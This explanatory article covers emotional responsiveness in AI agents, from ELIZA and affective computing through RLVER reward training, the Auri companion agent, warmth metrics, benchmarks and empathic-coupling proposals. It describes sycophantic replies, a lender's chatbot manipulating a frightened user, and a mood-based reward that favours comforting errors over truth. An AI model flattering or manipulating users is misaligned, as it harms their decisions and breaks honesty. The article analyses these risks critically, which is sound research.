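# Emotional responsiveness in AI agents and its effects on safety and persuasion

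## What does it mean for an AI agent to respond to emotion?

Emotional responsiveness is an AI agent's capacity to detect a person's emotional state and change its words or actions in response. The agent may be a chatbot, a tutoring program, a robot or a planning system, and it may infer emotion from a face, a voice, a pulse or typed text. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, mostly under the names affective computing and artificial empathy, and companies now train a version of it into the language models that run general-purpose chatbots. Supporters expect it to make agents safer, while critics expect it to make them better at influencing people, including in ways those people would reject on reflection.

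Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot on a Friday night. She lost her job that morning, and her rent is due on Monday. She feels sick with panic and cannot bring herself to tell her husband. She wants help filling in an application for a payday loan with a very high interest rate.

In a neutral reply, the agent walks her through the form field by field. In a warm reply, it opens with two sentences of sympathy, adds that anyone in her position would be frightened, and then gives the same walkthrough. In a compassionate reply, the agent may offer only a few words of sympathy, but it gives different help. It points out that the loan will probably cost her more than paying the rent late, drafts a short note asking the landlord for two more weeks, and offers to come back to the application if the landlord refuses. It also asks whether she would like help working out what to say to her husband. Removing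 the sympathy would make the warm reply the same as the neutral one, but it would leave nearly everything useful in the compassionate reply.

### Four capacities

Responding to emotion includes several abilities that an engineer can build separately: detecting an emotion, expressing one, adapting to one, and having an internal state coupled to the user's.

An AI agent always detects emotion by inference. Picard's *Affective Computing*, the 1995 MIT report that gave the field its name, used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for measuring outward behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to an underlying emotion. She illustrated this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that nobody can observe directly. In her example, a person is in one of three states (interest, distress or joy) and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state makes some observations,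 such as a particular inflection of the voice, more likely than others, and an algorithm computes which sequence of states best explains a run of observations. In a chat the observations are words, and the woman with the loan application makes the inference easy by naming her panic. The agent may have detected her panic but not acted on it, so the neutral reply does not prove that detection failed.

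Expression means producing words, tones or faces that people read as emotional. An agent can do this without detecting the user's emotions. Picard's example was the Macintosh of the time, which showed a smiling disk when the user inserted a disk, whatever the user's mood.

An agent adapts when it changes its behavior because of what it has detected. Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that moves on to harder exercises when the pupil plays well and looks pleased, and slows down and encourages the pupil when it detects frustration along with many wrong notes. If the pupil seems distressed but plays few wrong notes, the piece might be a moving requiem or a key might be stuck, and the program might need to ask the pupil for more information. To choose a response, the agent needs some idea of what caused the distress as well as the ability to detect it.

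*Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) gives an example of adaptation with hardly any expression. Alice has panic disorder and agoraphobia and avoids crowded buses, so she walks to work. A route planner that minimises time will recommend the bus, which she cannot take. A planner that models her fear and has information about an empty bus on a similar route, which Alice either has not heard of or believes to be crowded, will recommend that one. This planner shows empathy through the route it recommends, and its message need not contain anything kind.

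The remaining capacity is harder to observe from outside. An agent might have an internal variable that changes with the user's state and affects the agent's choices. For example, a number might rise with the user's distress, and the program might choose actions that lower it. Picard sorted computers into four kinds according to whether they can perceive emotion and whether they can express it. She deliberately left out computers that act on emotions of their own, calling the building of emotion into a machine's motives "a different issue". We can't tell from any of the three replies to the woman whether such a state lies behind it without inspecting the program.

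### Empathy, warmth and influence

Cognitive empathy is working out what another feels, without sharing the feeling. Shvo and McIlraith define it precisely for planning. Their agent stores what it knows as logical formulae, including formulae about belief, such as B_Alice φ, which means that Alice believes φ. To take her perspective, the agent plans using only what it thinks Alice believes. It is empathetic enough for the task if the best plans it finds this way are exactly the best plans Alice would find for herself. It then adds back what it knows and she does not (the empty bus) and looks for a better plan. A strength of the definition is that an agent can fail to meet it. But it makes the large assumption that the agent already has an accurate approximation of Alice's preferences, and it covers only her beliefs. Shvo and McIlraith leave a proper model of her emotions to later extensions.

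Affective empathy is having one's own state changed by another's state. In a person, that usually means feeling some of the same emotion. In a machine, it means a functional coupling of the kind just described, which does not imply experience. Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it. A machine's "motive" is whatever objective makes relief count when it selects an action. Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion need not occur together. For example, a planner could have excellent cognitive empathy for Alice but no objective that favours her.

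Warmth is the degree to which an agent's words lead people to infer friendly, trustworthy intent. Because warmth is defined by this effect on readers, a warm agent need not have any particular aim. Sycophancy can resemble warmth, but it means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that sacrifice truth or good advice. A sycophantic reply to the woman would praise the payday loan as a brave and decisive step. It might open with the same sentences as a warm reply, but it would comfort her while withholding something true that she needed to hear.

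Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. The compassionate reply is persuasive on this definition, since it tries to move her off the loan, and it does so by telling her what the loan costs. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. If the lender ran the chatbot, a reply could dwell on her dread of the conversation with her husband and suggest that, if she signs tonight, he never has to find out. That reply requires detection every bit as good as the compassionate one. (Real cases are often less clear, and where the boundary falls is a question of its own.)

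None of these definitions requires the machine to feel anything. Picard used "having emotions" descriptively for computers, as when an engineer labels the state of having received too much conflicting information "frustration", and she doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) starts from three facets that psychologists find in human empathy (affective, cognitive and motivational) and recasts them as seven behaviours that a user can observe. These include whether the agent understands the user's feelings correctly, whether its response suits the situation, and whether it carries earlier parts of the conversation forward. For the paper's purposes, it does not matter whether any inner mechanism resonates with the user.

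This is a sensible way to study chatbots, whose users see only inputs and outputs. But it leads Suh and colleagues to label the accurate recognition of feelings as affective, whereas under the definitions above it is part of cognitive empathy. More importantly, a scale built on users' perceptions measures how empathic an agent seems to them, and the woman with the loan application might well score the warm reply above the one that questions her plan.

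### From ELIZA to character training

Since the earliest chatbots, programs have been able to appear to respond to emotion without doing so. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that conversed by typewriter. It scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template. It could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, regardless of their meaning. When a user typed that her boyfriend called her depressed, the program printed "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED".

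Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on a Rogerian psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose. This assumption preserves the patient's sense of being heard, but Weizenbaum insisted that the patient supplied it. People still took to ELIZA so strongly that they wanted to be alone with it, a reaction that gave IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* its title. ELIZA had expression and minimal detection, and it adapted only the wording of its next line.

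Picard's 1995 report, and her 1997 book of the same name, made the subject a research programme. She defined affective computing broadly, as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions", and worked mostly on recognition, which ELIZA had lacked. Her later paper, *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, lists frustration, confusion, interest, distress, anger and joy as the states of most interest. An early objection came from a student, who asked her whether the topic might be "better left unexplored by humankind". She answered that the worst outcome of recognising and inducing emotion might be malicious manipulation, and that cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad purposes.

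Ten years after the report, interest had shifted from single moments of emotion to relationships. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Bickmore and Picard defined relational agents as computational artefacts designed to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. They built one, an animated exercise adviser called Laura, which made small talk, remembered personal details from earlier sessions and offered empathy. In a month-long experiment, they asked 101 people to use the system daily and compared Laura with an agent that gave equivalent exercise help without the relationship-building. Users respected, liked and trusted Laura more and were keener to keep working with it, but they did not exercise significantly more.

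That null result is weak evidence, because Bickmore and Picard had calculated that they needed 90 people to detect a difference in exercise, and only 41 of the sedentary participants finished. A month is also a short time to change a habit. Still, the study separates how people regard an agent from what it does for them, two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Laura expressed emotion through speech, gesture and face, but received information about the user's feelings only through menu choices.

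Language models removed the need for menus and scripts. Developers start with a model that predicts text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes one way to use this stage to shape a model's manner deliberately. For Claude 3, Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person and trained the model towards them, mostly on material that the model itself had generated. In one trait, the model wants a warm relationship with users but also considers it important that they understand that an AI cannot develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Anthropic rejected the option of having the model adopt the views of whoever it is talking to, calling it "pandering and insincere", and considered an excessive desire to be engaging a character flaw. So by 2024 at least one developer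 was trying to train for warmth and against something close to sycophancy in a single procedure, though evidence on whether this combination works has to come from other sources.

### Two senses of safety

When people call an agent safe, they may be referring to its conduct or to its effect on the person who relies on it. Conduct includes whether the agent states falsehoods, assists with a dangerous request, or takes an action that harms someone. Anthropic presented character training as a way to make models behave well, which is safety in this first sense. The second sense concerns whether the person's health, decisions and relationships end up better or worse.

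An agent can meet every standard of conduct and still leave the user worse off. Suppose the woman keeps writing to the chatbot every night for a year. Each reply is accurate, kind and within the rules, but by the end she confides in nobody else. That would be emotional reliance, which is dependence on an AI system for comfort or company that displaces other support or is hard to give up. Bickmore and Picard already raised the possibility that relational agents would replace users' bonds with other people, though they thought an agent might equally strengthen those bonds, for instance by putting its user in touch with a friend after a run of bad days at work. A chatbot could also fail on conduct but help her, for example by giving the wrong figure for the interest on the loan but prompting the phone call to her sister that gets her through the month. A test that inspects single replies can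 catch the wrong figure, but it will miss reliance that develops over a year.

### The hope and the worry

The hope is that an agent that detects distress and treats it as bad will avoid causing it. Much of the appeal is that such an agent would change course whenever people began to suffer, even in situations its designer had not foreseen. Rules protect people only in the situations their author foresaw, and they can conflict with each other. Picard pointed out that it is easy to construct conflicts in which Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are supposed to keep robots from harming anyone, leave the robot unable to reach a decision.

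The same capacity could also help an agent find where a person will give way. The information it needs to comfort the woman with the loan application is nearly the same information it needs to get her to sign it. Detecting fear or loneliness does not determine how the agent will use that information, and a person's trust gives the agent more influence. Bickmore and Picard warned that agents that earn trust over time could give marketers a more powerful means of persuasion than passive advertising, and that people who come to base their beliefs and values on such agents would be open to manipulation and possibly control.

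Shvo and McIlraith, who want assistive agents to be empathetic, concede that empathy can also serve malicious or self-serving ends. They cite Barnett and Thompson's 1985 finding that empathy and Machiavellianism are negatively correlated in people, so those willing to manipulate others often lack the empathy that would help them do it. An engineer who builds an empathetic agent supplies that ability, and whether the agent tries to manipulate people then depends on the objective the developer, or the developer's customer, gives it.

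## How are language models made to respond to emotion, and how is it measured?

A developer can bring emotion into a language model through the instructions given before a conversation, the examples in its training data, the reward used in training, or a surrounding program that stores a mood from one day to the next. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 studies and classified 32% as work on understanding emotion, 30% as work on expressing it, and 25% as work on reasoning about emotion or simulating it internally. In a chatbot, one language model usually both understands and expresses emotion, so a change meant to affect its manner can also affect which emotions it recognizes.

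### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's first message. The model generates each reply from this text and the conversation so far, so an instruction to acknowledge feelings before giving advice makes the model more likely to do that. A developer can rewrite the prompt in minutes because this doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), but can only use it to bring out abilities that the model already has.

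Suh and colleagues tested such a prompt with 109 employees of a large technology company, who brought real problems to a chatbot over about four weeks. Each person used one of four chatbots without knowing which. One was plain GPT-4, and another was the same model with a system prompt that included reflective questions on the seven empathic behaviours in their scale. Users rated the prompted version highest. Plain GPT-4 scored 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for differences between users and tasks. However, the prompt and the questionnaire covered the same seven behaviours, so part of the gain may come from that overlap.

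Prompted empathy often fails when the model names the feeling but doesn't change how it responds. One user in the study, worried about several projects at once, received seven suggestions and replied that the list was overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and sent three more, and the user called its empathy superficial. Conversations with at least one reply that the user marked as poor scored 0.66 points lower overall, nearly twice the difference between GPT-4 with the prompt and without it.

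### Fine-tuning on supportive dialogue

Fine-tuning a model to respond to emotion changes its weights, usually by training it on conversations in which one person supports another. EmpatheticDialogues contains about 25,000 short conversations by crowdworkers, in which one person describes a situation tied to a named emotion and the other responds. ESConv has fewer but longer conversations. It labels each of the supporter's turns with a strategy: asking a question, restating the problem, reflecting the person's feelings, disclosing a similar experience, affirming and reassuring, making a suggestion, giving information, or other. Telling the woman who wants the payday loan "You sound frightened about Monday" would count as reflecting her feelings, and proposing a note to the landlord would count as a suggestion.

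During training, the model receives a conversation up to the point where the supporter speaks. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply the human supporter wrote, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. Some systems predict the strategy label first, then write a reply to match. After many thousands of examples, the model's output resembles what supporters in the collection tended to write at that point. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on ordinary answers rewritten in a warmer style, mainly to test how warmth affects accuracy.

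This method trains a model to imitate the original replies, whether or not they helped. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, criticise it for scarce data, rigid dialogue structures and poor generalisation to new situations. Suh and colleagues suspect that models produce the long lists their users disliked partly because the training datasets reward giving all the support in a single reply. A model can also learn to copy self-disclosure, such as a human supporter's remark that she once lost her job too, but the model would be making the experience up.

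### Reinforcement learning with an emotional reward

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. It lets the model try a reply, scores the result and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues, who work at Tencent, applied this to emotional support by using the mood of a simulated user as the score. Their method, RLVER, runs as follows:

1. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user. It receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
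2. The model in training writes a reply.
3. The simulator reasons about how this person would feel on reading the reply, sets a new emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message.
4. The exchange continues until the user's emotional goal is met, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed.
5. The final score becomes the reward for the whole conversation: r = e_T / 100, where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn, T.

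The team wrote 500 supportive scenarios and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on them. They tried two training algorithms: PPO, which limits how much any one update can change the model, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. They also trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply. The training prompt gave the model the goal of improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to that friend.

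| Model | Emotional support score | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before RLVER | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, without written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, without written reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 79.9 | 80.9 |

The best version almost matched GPT-4o at emotional support, and the share of its support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. It also kept most of its ability in mathematics and coding. In everyday chat, which the training scenarios did not cover, it remained about 19 points behind GPT-4o. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to conversations with DeepSeek-V3.

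Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the score follows from reasoning steps that the simulator writes down. The word has a stricter meaning in mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with a known correct one. The simulator's score can't be checked this way because there is no known correct value for how much better a simulated person feels.

Models trained without written reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic comfort, such as "I'm here for you". Wang and colleagues also found that RLVER shifted the model from a solution-centred style towards an empathic one. They count this as a success, and it may be one for a person who wants to be heard, but the woman with the loan application got most of her help from the solutions.

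### Agents with a lasting emotional state

In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a program around an existing language model to give it a mood of its own that lasts overnight, which none of the previous methods does. Their companion agent, Auri, has a pet-like appearance and lives in a messaging app. It also has a simulated daily life, in which it studies, rests or goes to a concert and posts about it.

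The program stores Auri's emotional state at time t as four components, S_t = ⟨H_t, V_t, M_t, G_t⟩. H_t holds three numbers: energy (0 to 1); valence, or how pleasant the mood is (−1 to 1); and arousal, or how excited the mood is (0 to 1). V_t holds the strengths of twelve drives, such as curiosity and the wish to help others. M_t is a memory of past conversations and events, and G_t is a description of Auri's personality, which the program adjusts to suit the current mood.

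To choose Auri's next activity, the program scores each candidate:

score = w × (match with bodily drives) + (1 − w) × (match with psychological and social drives)

The weight w rises as energy falls, so a tired Auri is more likely to rest. The effect is mild because Qin and colleagues set w to 1 minus the logistic function of energy, so w ranges only from about 0.27 at full energy to 0.5 at zero energy. Each activity then changes the state. Demanding activities lower energy, good outcomes raise valence, and a compulsory night's rest moves all three numbers back towards their normal values. At the end of the day, the program adds a summary of the day's conversations to memory.

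When a user writes, the program turns the three numbers into descriptive labels and estimates the user's mood from the message. It then picks a strategy, such as active listening if the user is distressed. It combines the labels, relevant memories, Auri's character and a set of safety rules into one prompt, and the language model uses this prompt to write the reply. If a separate check finds a medium or high risk to the user, the program switches to a calming response.

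Suppose Auri starts Friday evening with an energy of 0.5 and a long run lowers it to 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The prompt now contains the label "tired". A user says she is nervous about an interview in the morning, and Auri sends a kind but subdued reply. Overnight, the program raises Auri's energy to 0.45 and stores a note about the interview. On Saturday the prompt contains a more rested label and the note, so Auri opens cheerfully by asking how the interview went. The run affected this new message through H_t, and the conversation affected it through M_t.

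Pleasant exchanges with the user also raise Auri's valence, but most changes in its mood come from its simulated activities. Auri therefore differs from homeostatic agents, whose internal state can be made to depend on another's distress. This design has its own weakness, which is that a mood unrelated to the user can affect Auri's replies. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, low valence makes Auri self-focused and withdrawn until a pleasant meal raises its valence again. A user who needed comfort before the meal might have found Auri inattentive.

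Qin and colleagues tested Auri with 96 people aged 18 to 26. Of these, 54 took part in a 14-day trial and the other 42 in a 7-day trial, which the researchers describe together as a 21-day study. In the shorter trial, each person used the full Auri for five days and a simpler chatbot for two, in one order or the other. The simpler chatbot remembered facts but had no moods or activities. Users rated the change in how they felt after chatting on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change. The average was 3.24 for the simpler chatbot and 3.67 for the full Auri, though the three extra days with the full Auri may account for some of that difference.

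The longer trial was designed to separate the effects of the system's parts. One group used Auri without its emotional component in the first week and with it in the second, and their average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.93. But a group that had the full system throughout rose from 3.17 to 3.83. With 15 people in one group and 12 in the other, the 0.07 difference between their gains is no evidence that the emotional component caused the improvement, which growing familiarity with the system would also explain.

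Auri's memory seems to be a large part of its appeal, since 17 of the 18 interviewees brought up its recall of earlier conversations. Survey respondents judged whether Auri's help suited the situation, but the survey did not test whether the advice was correct.

### Measuring warmth

Researchers can also score the warmth of a text without asking any reader about it. A language model can calculate how probable a given reply is after a given opening, by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is the reply's log-likelihood. A warmth metric compares the log-likelihood after an opening that suggests closeness with the log-likelihood after one that suggests distance:

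warmth(r) = [log P(r | "My friend said") − log P(r | "The stranger said")] / n

Here r is the reply and n is its length in tokens. In practice one would average over several warm and several cold openings. A positive score means the reply sounds more like something a friend would say.

The following numbers are invented. A 16-token reply that begins with sympathy for the woman's panic has a log-likelihood of −40.0 after the warm opening and −44.8 after the cold one. Dividing the difference of 4.8 by 16 gives a warmth of 0.30, so each token is on average about 35% more probable from a friend than from a stranger. A 16-token instruction about which box to fill in has log-likelihoods of −62.0 and −60.4, which give a warmth of −0.10.

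Dividing by n prevents a long reply from scoring high merely because it is long, but it also lowers the score when a warm reply includes neutral text. If the sympathy is followed by 48 tokens of instructions that are equally probable after either opening, the score for the whole message falls from 0.30 to 0.075. The metric takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it is useful for checking whether training has changed a model's style. It doesn't measure the model's purpose or the truth of what it writes. A lender's chatbot that coaxed the woman into signing could score higher than one that plainly explained the interest. Casual wording may also raise the score, since friends tend to write casually.

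### Asking the user

User ratings come closer to capturing how people experience warmth and empathy. In the study by Suh and colleagues, each user went back through a finished conversation and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on overall empathy and on each of the seven behaviours, or marked empathy as irrelevant to that reply. Users considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the replies. The seven ratings were so strongly correlated that they behave almost like a single score, although about 8% of the fully rated replies scored well on one behaviour and poorly on another.

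These ratings also reflect wishes that the chatbot had no way of knowing. One user marked replies down for not including videos, despite never having asked for them. An outside rater who sees only the transcript will miss this, and so will a language model. When Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 672 of the conversations, it matched the user's rating 48.7% of the time. Answering "very good" every time would have matched about 47% of the time. Replacing users with an automatic judge therefore loses much of the information that makes their ratings useful.

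Users are less reliable judges of what they cannot check. Their overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with their own reports of task success. Useful replies may have felt empathic, or a pleasant conversation may have made the result look better than it was. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What emotional-intelligence benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks make models easy to compare because they give every model the same test and report a score. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* that existing benchmarks often lack a sound account of what emotion is, and so may measure the wrong thing.

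Psychologists disagree about what emotions are, and this affects how language models should be tested. Paul Ekman held that a few basic emotions, such as fear and anger, occur in many cultures and have characteristic facial expressions. If he is right, asking a model to match a face or a sentence to a label is a reasonable test. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain constructs emotions from bodily feelings and learned concepts, so the same sensations can be anxiety in one setting and excitement in another. On her view, a short story without its context may have no single correct label, and one answer key will not fit every culture. According to appraisal theories, emotions arise from a person's continuing judgement of how events affect their goals. If so, a single question and answer is too short to show whether a model can follow someone's feelings as they change.

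Parks and colleagues draw up twelve criteria that take these theories into account, without choosing between them, and compare existing tests against the criteria. These include testing over several turns, covering more than one culture and penalising harmful replies. In EQ-Bench, models rate the intensity of named emotions in dialogues written by GPT-4, but the test doesn't cover what they would say to the characters. EmoBench uses multiple-choice questions, some of them about choosing a suitable action, but doesn't score whether the action would do harm. In EmotionQueen, GPT-4 wrote the roughly 10,000 statements and also graded the replies, so a model might score well because its replies resemble GPT-4's.

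Their review includes SAGE, the simulator on which RLVER is built. They credit it for holding a full conversation and for checking its scores against questionnaires used in counselling psychology. They object that the judge is itself a language model, whose simulated feelings may differ from a real person's. The problem is more serious for RLVER, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score, even where the simulator is wrong about people.

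The complaint about narrow coverage is more convincing than the one about theory, and Parks and colleagues themselves praise EmoBench for its psychological grounding. People made good use of thermometers long before they had a settled theory of heat, and a benchmark could likewise be useful if its scores predicted how real users fared. The shortage of evidence on whether they do seems a bigger defect than the choice between Ekman's and Barrett's theories of emotion.

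Parks and colleagues propose a pass-or-fail safety threshold for each use, together with separate scores for sensing, explaining, responding and adapting. Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, funded the work, and the proposal does not yet include test results. Separate scores would be particularly valuable because Parks and colleagues consider a system that exploits people less emotionally intelligent than one that helps them, and a single score built on that view could hide how well a manipulative system reads its users.

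### Why a reward for feeling better can favour comfort over truth

RLVER trains a model to raise a simulated user's emotion score. The reward is the score at the final turn T divided by 100, r = e_T / 100, and it doesn't measure whether the model's replies are true. Suppose the simulator plays the woman with the loan application and, using invented scores, a reply that sympathises and praises her plan leaves her at 75, while a reply that tells her what the loan will cost leaves her at 55. The rewards are 0.75 and 0.55, so training makes the first kind of reply more likely. The interest falls due weeks after the simulation ends, too late to lower the score.

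An honest reply can sometimes earn more reward than a comforting one. RLVER's simulated users have goals and hidden intentions, so a woman who secretly hoped that someone would talk her out of the loan might feel better after the second reply. Real users also care about accuracy. One participant in the study by Suh and colleagues said that a wrong answer delivered with emotion "isn't helpful". But RLVER rewards a true statement only to the extent that it makes the simulated user feel better by the end of the conversation, and it doesn't penalize a comforting error that the user never notices.

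One remedy is to reward a later outcome. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that agents should aim at a person's long-term well-being and balance immediate feelings against later goals. They would collect records of people's beliefs, goals, actions and the results, build causal models from them, and train agents in simulations based on those models. An agent trained this way could learn that an unwelcome warning leads to a better month. But it would need a detailed, continuing record of each user's private life, and its simulator would have to predict months of that life, whereas RLVER's simulator has to predict ten turns of a conversation.

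## Can an agent be made safer by giving it a stake in others' distress?

One proposal for making agents safer is to design them so that another's distress worsens their own condition. It builds on Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is a living body's process of keeping variables such as temperature and blood sugar within survivable limits. In Wyrick's summary of their view (*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, 2025), a machine that must keep a virtual body within such limits gains something like a living thing's vulnerability and urge to preserve itself, and may come to show empathy.

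*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues, 2023) argues that a safe agent must itself be vulnerable, so that it has something at stake, and that its state must be tied to the harm others suffer. The paper reasons that cognitive empathy alone can serve a harmful agent, and that a machine that loses nothing when people suffer has no reason of its own to hold back.

Vulnerability and coupling are separate requirements, and an engineer could build either without the other. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns coupling.

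### Agents that must keep themselves fed

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested coupling in small simulations. Each agent has an internal energy level, and a quantity called the drive, D, measures how far that level is from its target. The agent learns by reinforcement, and its reward at each step is the fall in its drive:

r_{t+1} = k × (D_t − D_{t+1})

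Here D_t is the drive at time t and k is a positive constant that sets the scale. Eating when hungry gives a positive reward, and growing hungrier gives a negative one. The agent can't gain reward overall by starving itself and then eating, because it loses at least as much while the drive rises as it gains when the drive falls.

The simulation imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food when only one of them could reach it. An agent called the Possessor has food, and an agent called the Partner depends on the Possessor for it. Each has either High or Low energy. A High agent drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats. The Possessor can EAT, which restores its own energy, or PASS, which restores the Partner's. The episode fails if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

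Yoshida and Man varied two things: whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy, and whether the Partner's drive counted in the Possessor's own, which they call affective empathy. The coupled drive is

D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

with the weight w set to 0.5. They trained 20 agents in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
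|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same as None |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food very often, needed or not, and episodes grew long |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was Low, and episodes grew long |

A single step shows why. Yoshida and Man set the drive to −ln P\*, where P\* measures how desirable a state is and equals 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. A High agent therefore has a drive of 0.05 and a Low agent a drive of 3.00, a difference of 2.94. Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low and k is 1. If the Possessor chooses EAT, it stays High and the Partner stays Low, so neither drive changes. If it chooses PASS, the Partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the Possessor skips a meal and has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, so its own drive rises by 0.29 on average.

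| Action | Expected reward, own drive only | Expected reward, coupled (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | 0 | 0 |
| PASS | −0.29 | 0.5 × 2.94 − 0.29 = +1.18 |

Without coupling, sharing slightly lowers the Possessor's reward. Letting the Possessor see the Partner's energy changes neither number in the middle column, so this information gives it no reason to share. With coupling, sharing gives the Possessor a higher reward than not sharing in this state whenever the weight w exceeds 0.1. The weight also determines who eats first. If both agents are Low, the reward is 2.94 for EAT and only 1.47 for PASS, so an agent that considered only the next step would feed itself before helping.

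The same pattern appeared in two more complex worlds. In the first, a row of five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far right and carry it to a Partner stuck on the left. Energy was now continuous, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with each meal. Coupled agents that couldn't see the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its drive varied widely. In the second, a two-dimensional field, both agents could move, eat and share. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7, or that had a rare random accident, could not move until the other brought it food. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either world.

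Yoshida and Man included the Partner's drive in the reward, so it is not very surprising that the agents acted to lower it. The simulations do show that agents can learn to help, even when they have to travel to do so, and that observation makes the help better targeted once they have a motive to give it. They don't test the effect of vulnerability, which would require a Possessor with no needs of its own, rewarded only for lowering the Partner's drive. In the single-step example, such an agent would earn 2.94 for PASS and risk nothing, so it would share more readily than the vulnerable one.

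*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a vulnerable agent, one that can break down and reach states from which it never recovers, will try to keep as many future options open as it can. Other agents can widen those options by pooling resources and information. If agents depend on one another enough, protecting others becomes a good long-term way for an agent to protect itself, and it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. On this account, a designer doesn't have to add a term that couples the agent's internal state to theirs.

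The result from Yoshida and Man's field is a small piece of evidence against this. Each agent would sometimes need rescue, yet the agents did not learn to rescue each other without coupling. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that agents with richer models of the world and longer horizons might learn to do so. The harder problem is that this kind of care lasts only while the other party is useful. People would most need protection from an agent once it no longer depended on them, but by then it would have lost this reason to care about them.

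### Learning about harm from one's own experience

Yoshida and Man gave the coupled agents exact access to the Partner's drive. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had already tried a method that needs no such access, in which the agent estimates how it would fare in the other's position. Ordinary deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Empathic deep Q-learning keeps that network and trains a further one, Q_emp, which chooses the actions. Their training targets are:

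y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s′_swap, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and each maximum is taken over the next action a′. s′_swap is s′ with the two agents' positions exchanged. The weight β measures selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at 0 it considers only the other agent's estimated prospects.

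In one experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The robot learned from its own collisions which positions were dangerous, and it applied that knowledge to the cat by evaluating the grid with their positions swapped. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because a harmed cat left the grid and the cat was the only danger to the robot.

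In another experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery each one took was worth 1.0 to them, the second 0.9, and so on. If the robot took all nine, it would get 5.4 and the human nothing, while a five-four split would give them a combined 7.4. Rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary robots with hand-written penalties, such as −100 for harming the cat, which also reduced the harm. The case for the empathic version is therefore that a designer need not list every harm in advance. But the designer must still specify who counts as an "other". In these experiments, the designer also wrote the code for the swap, which worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

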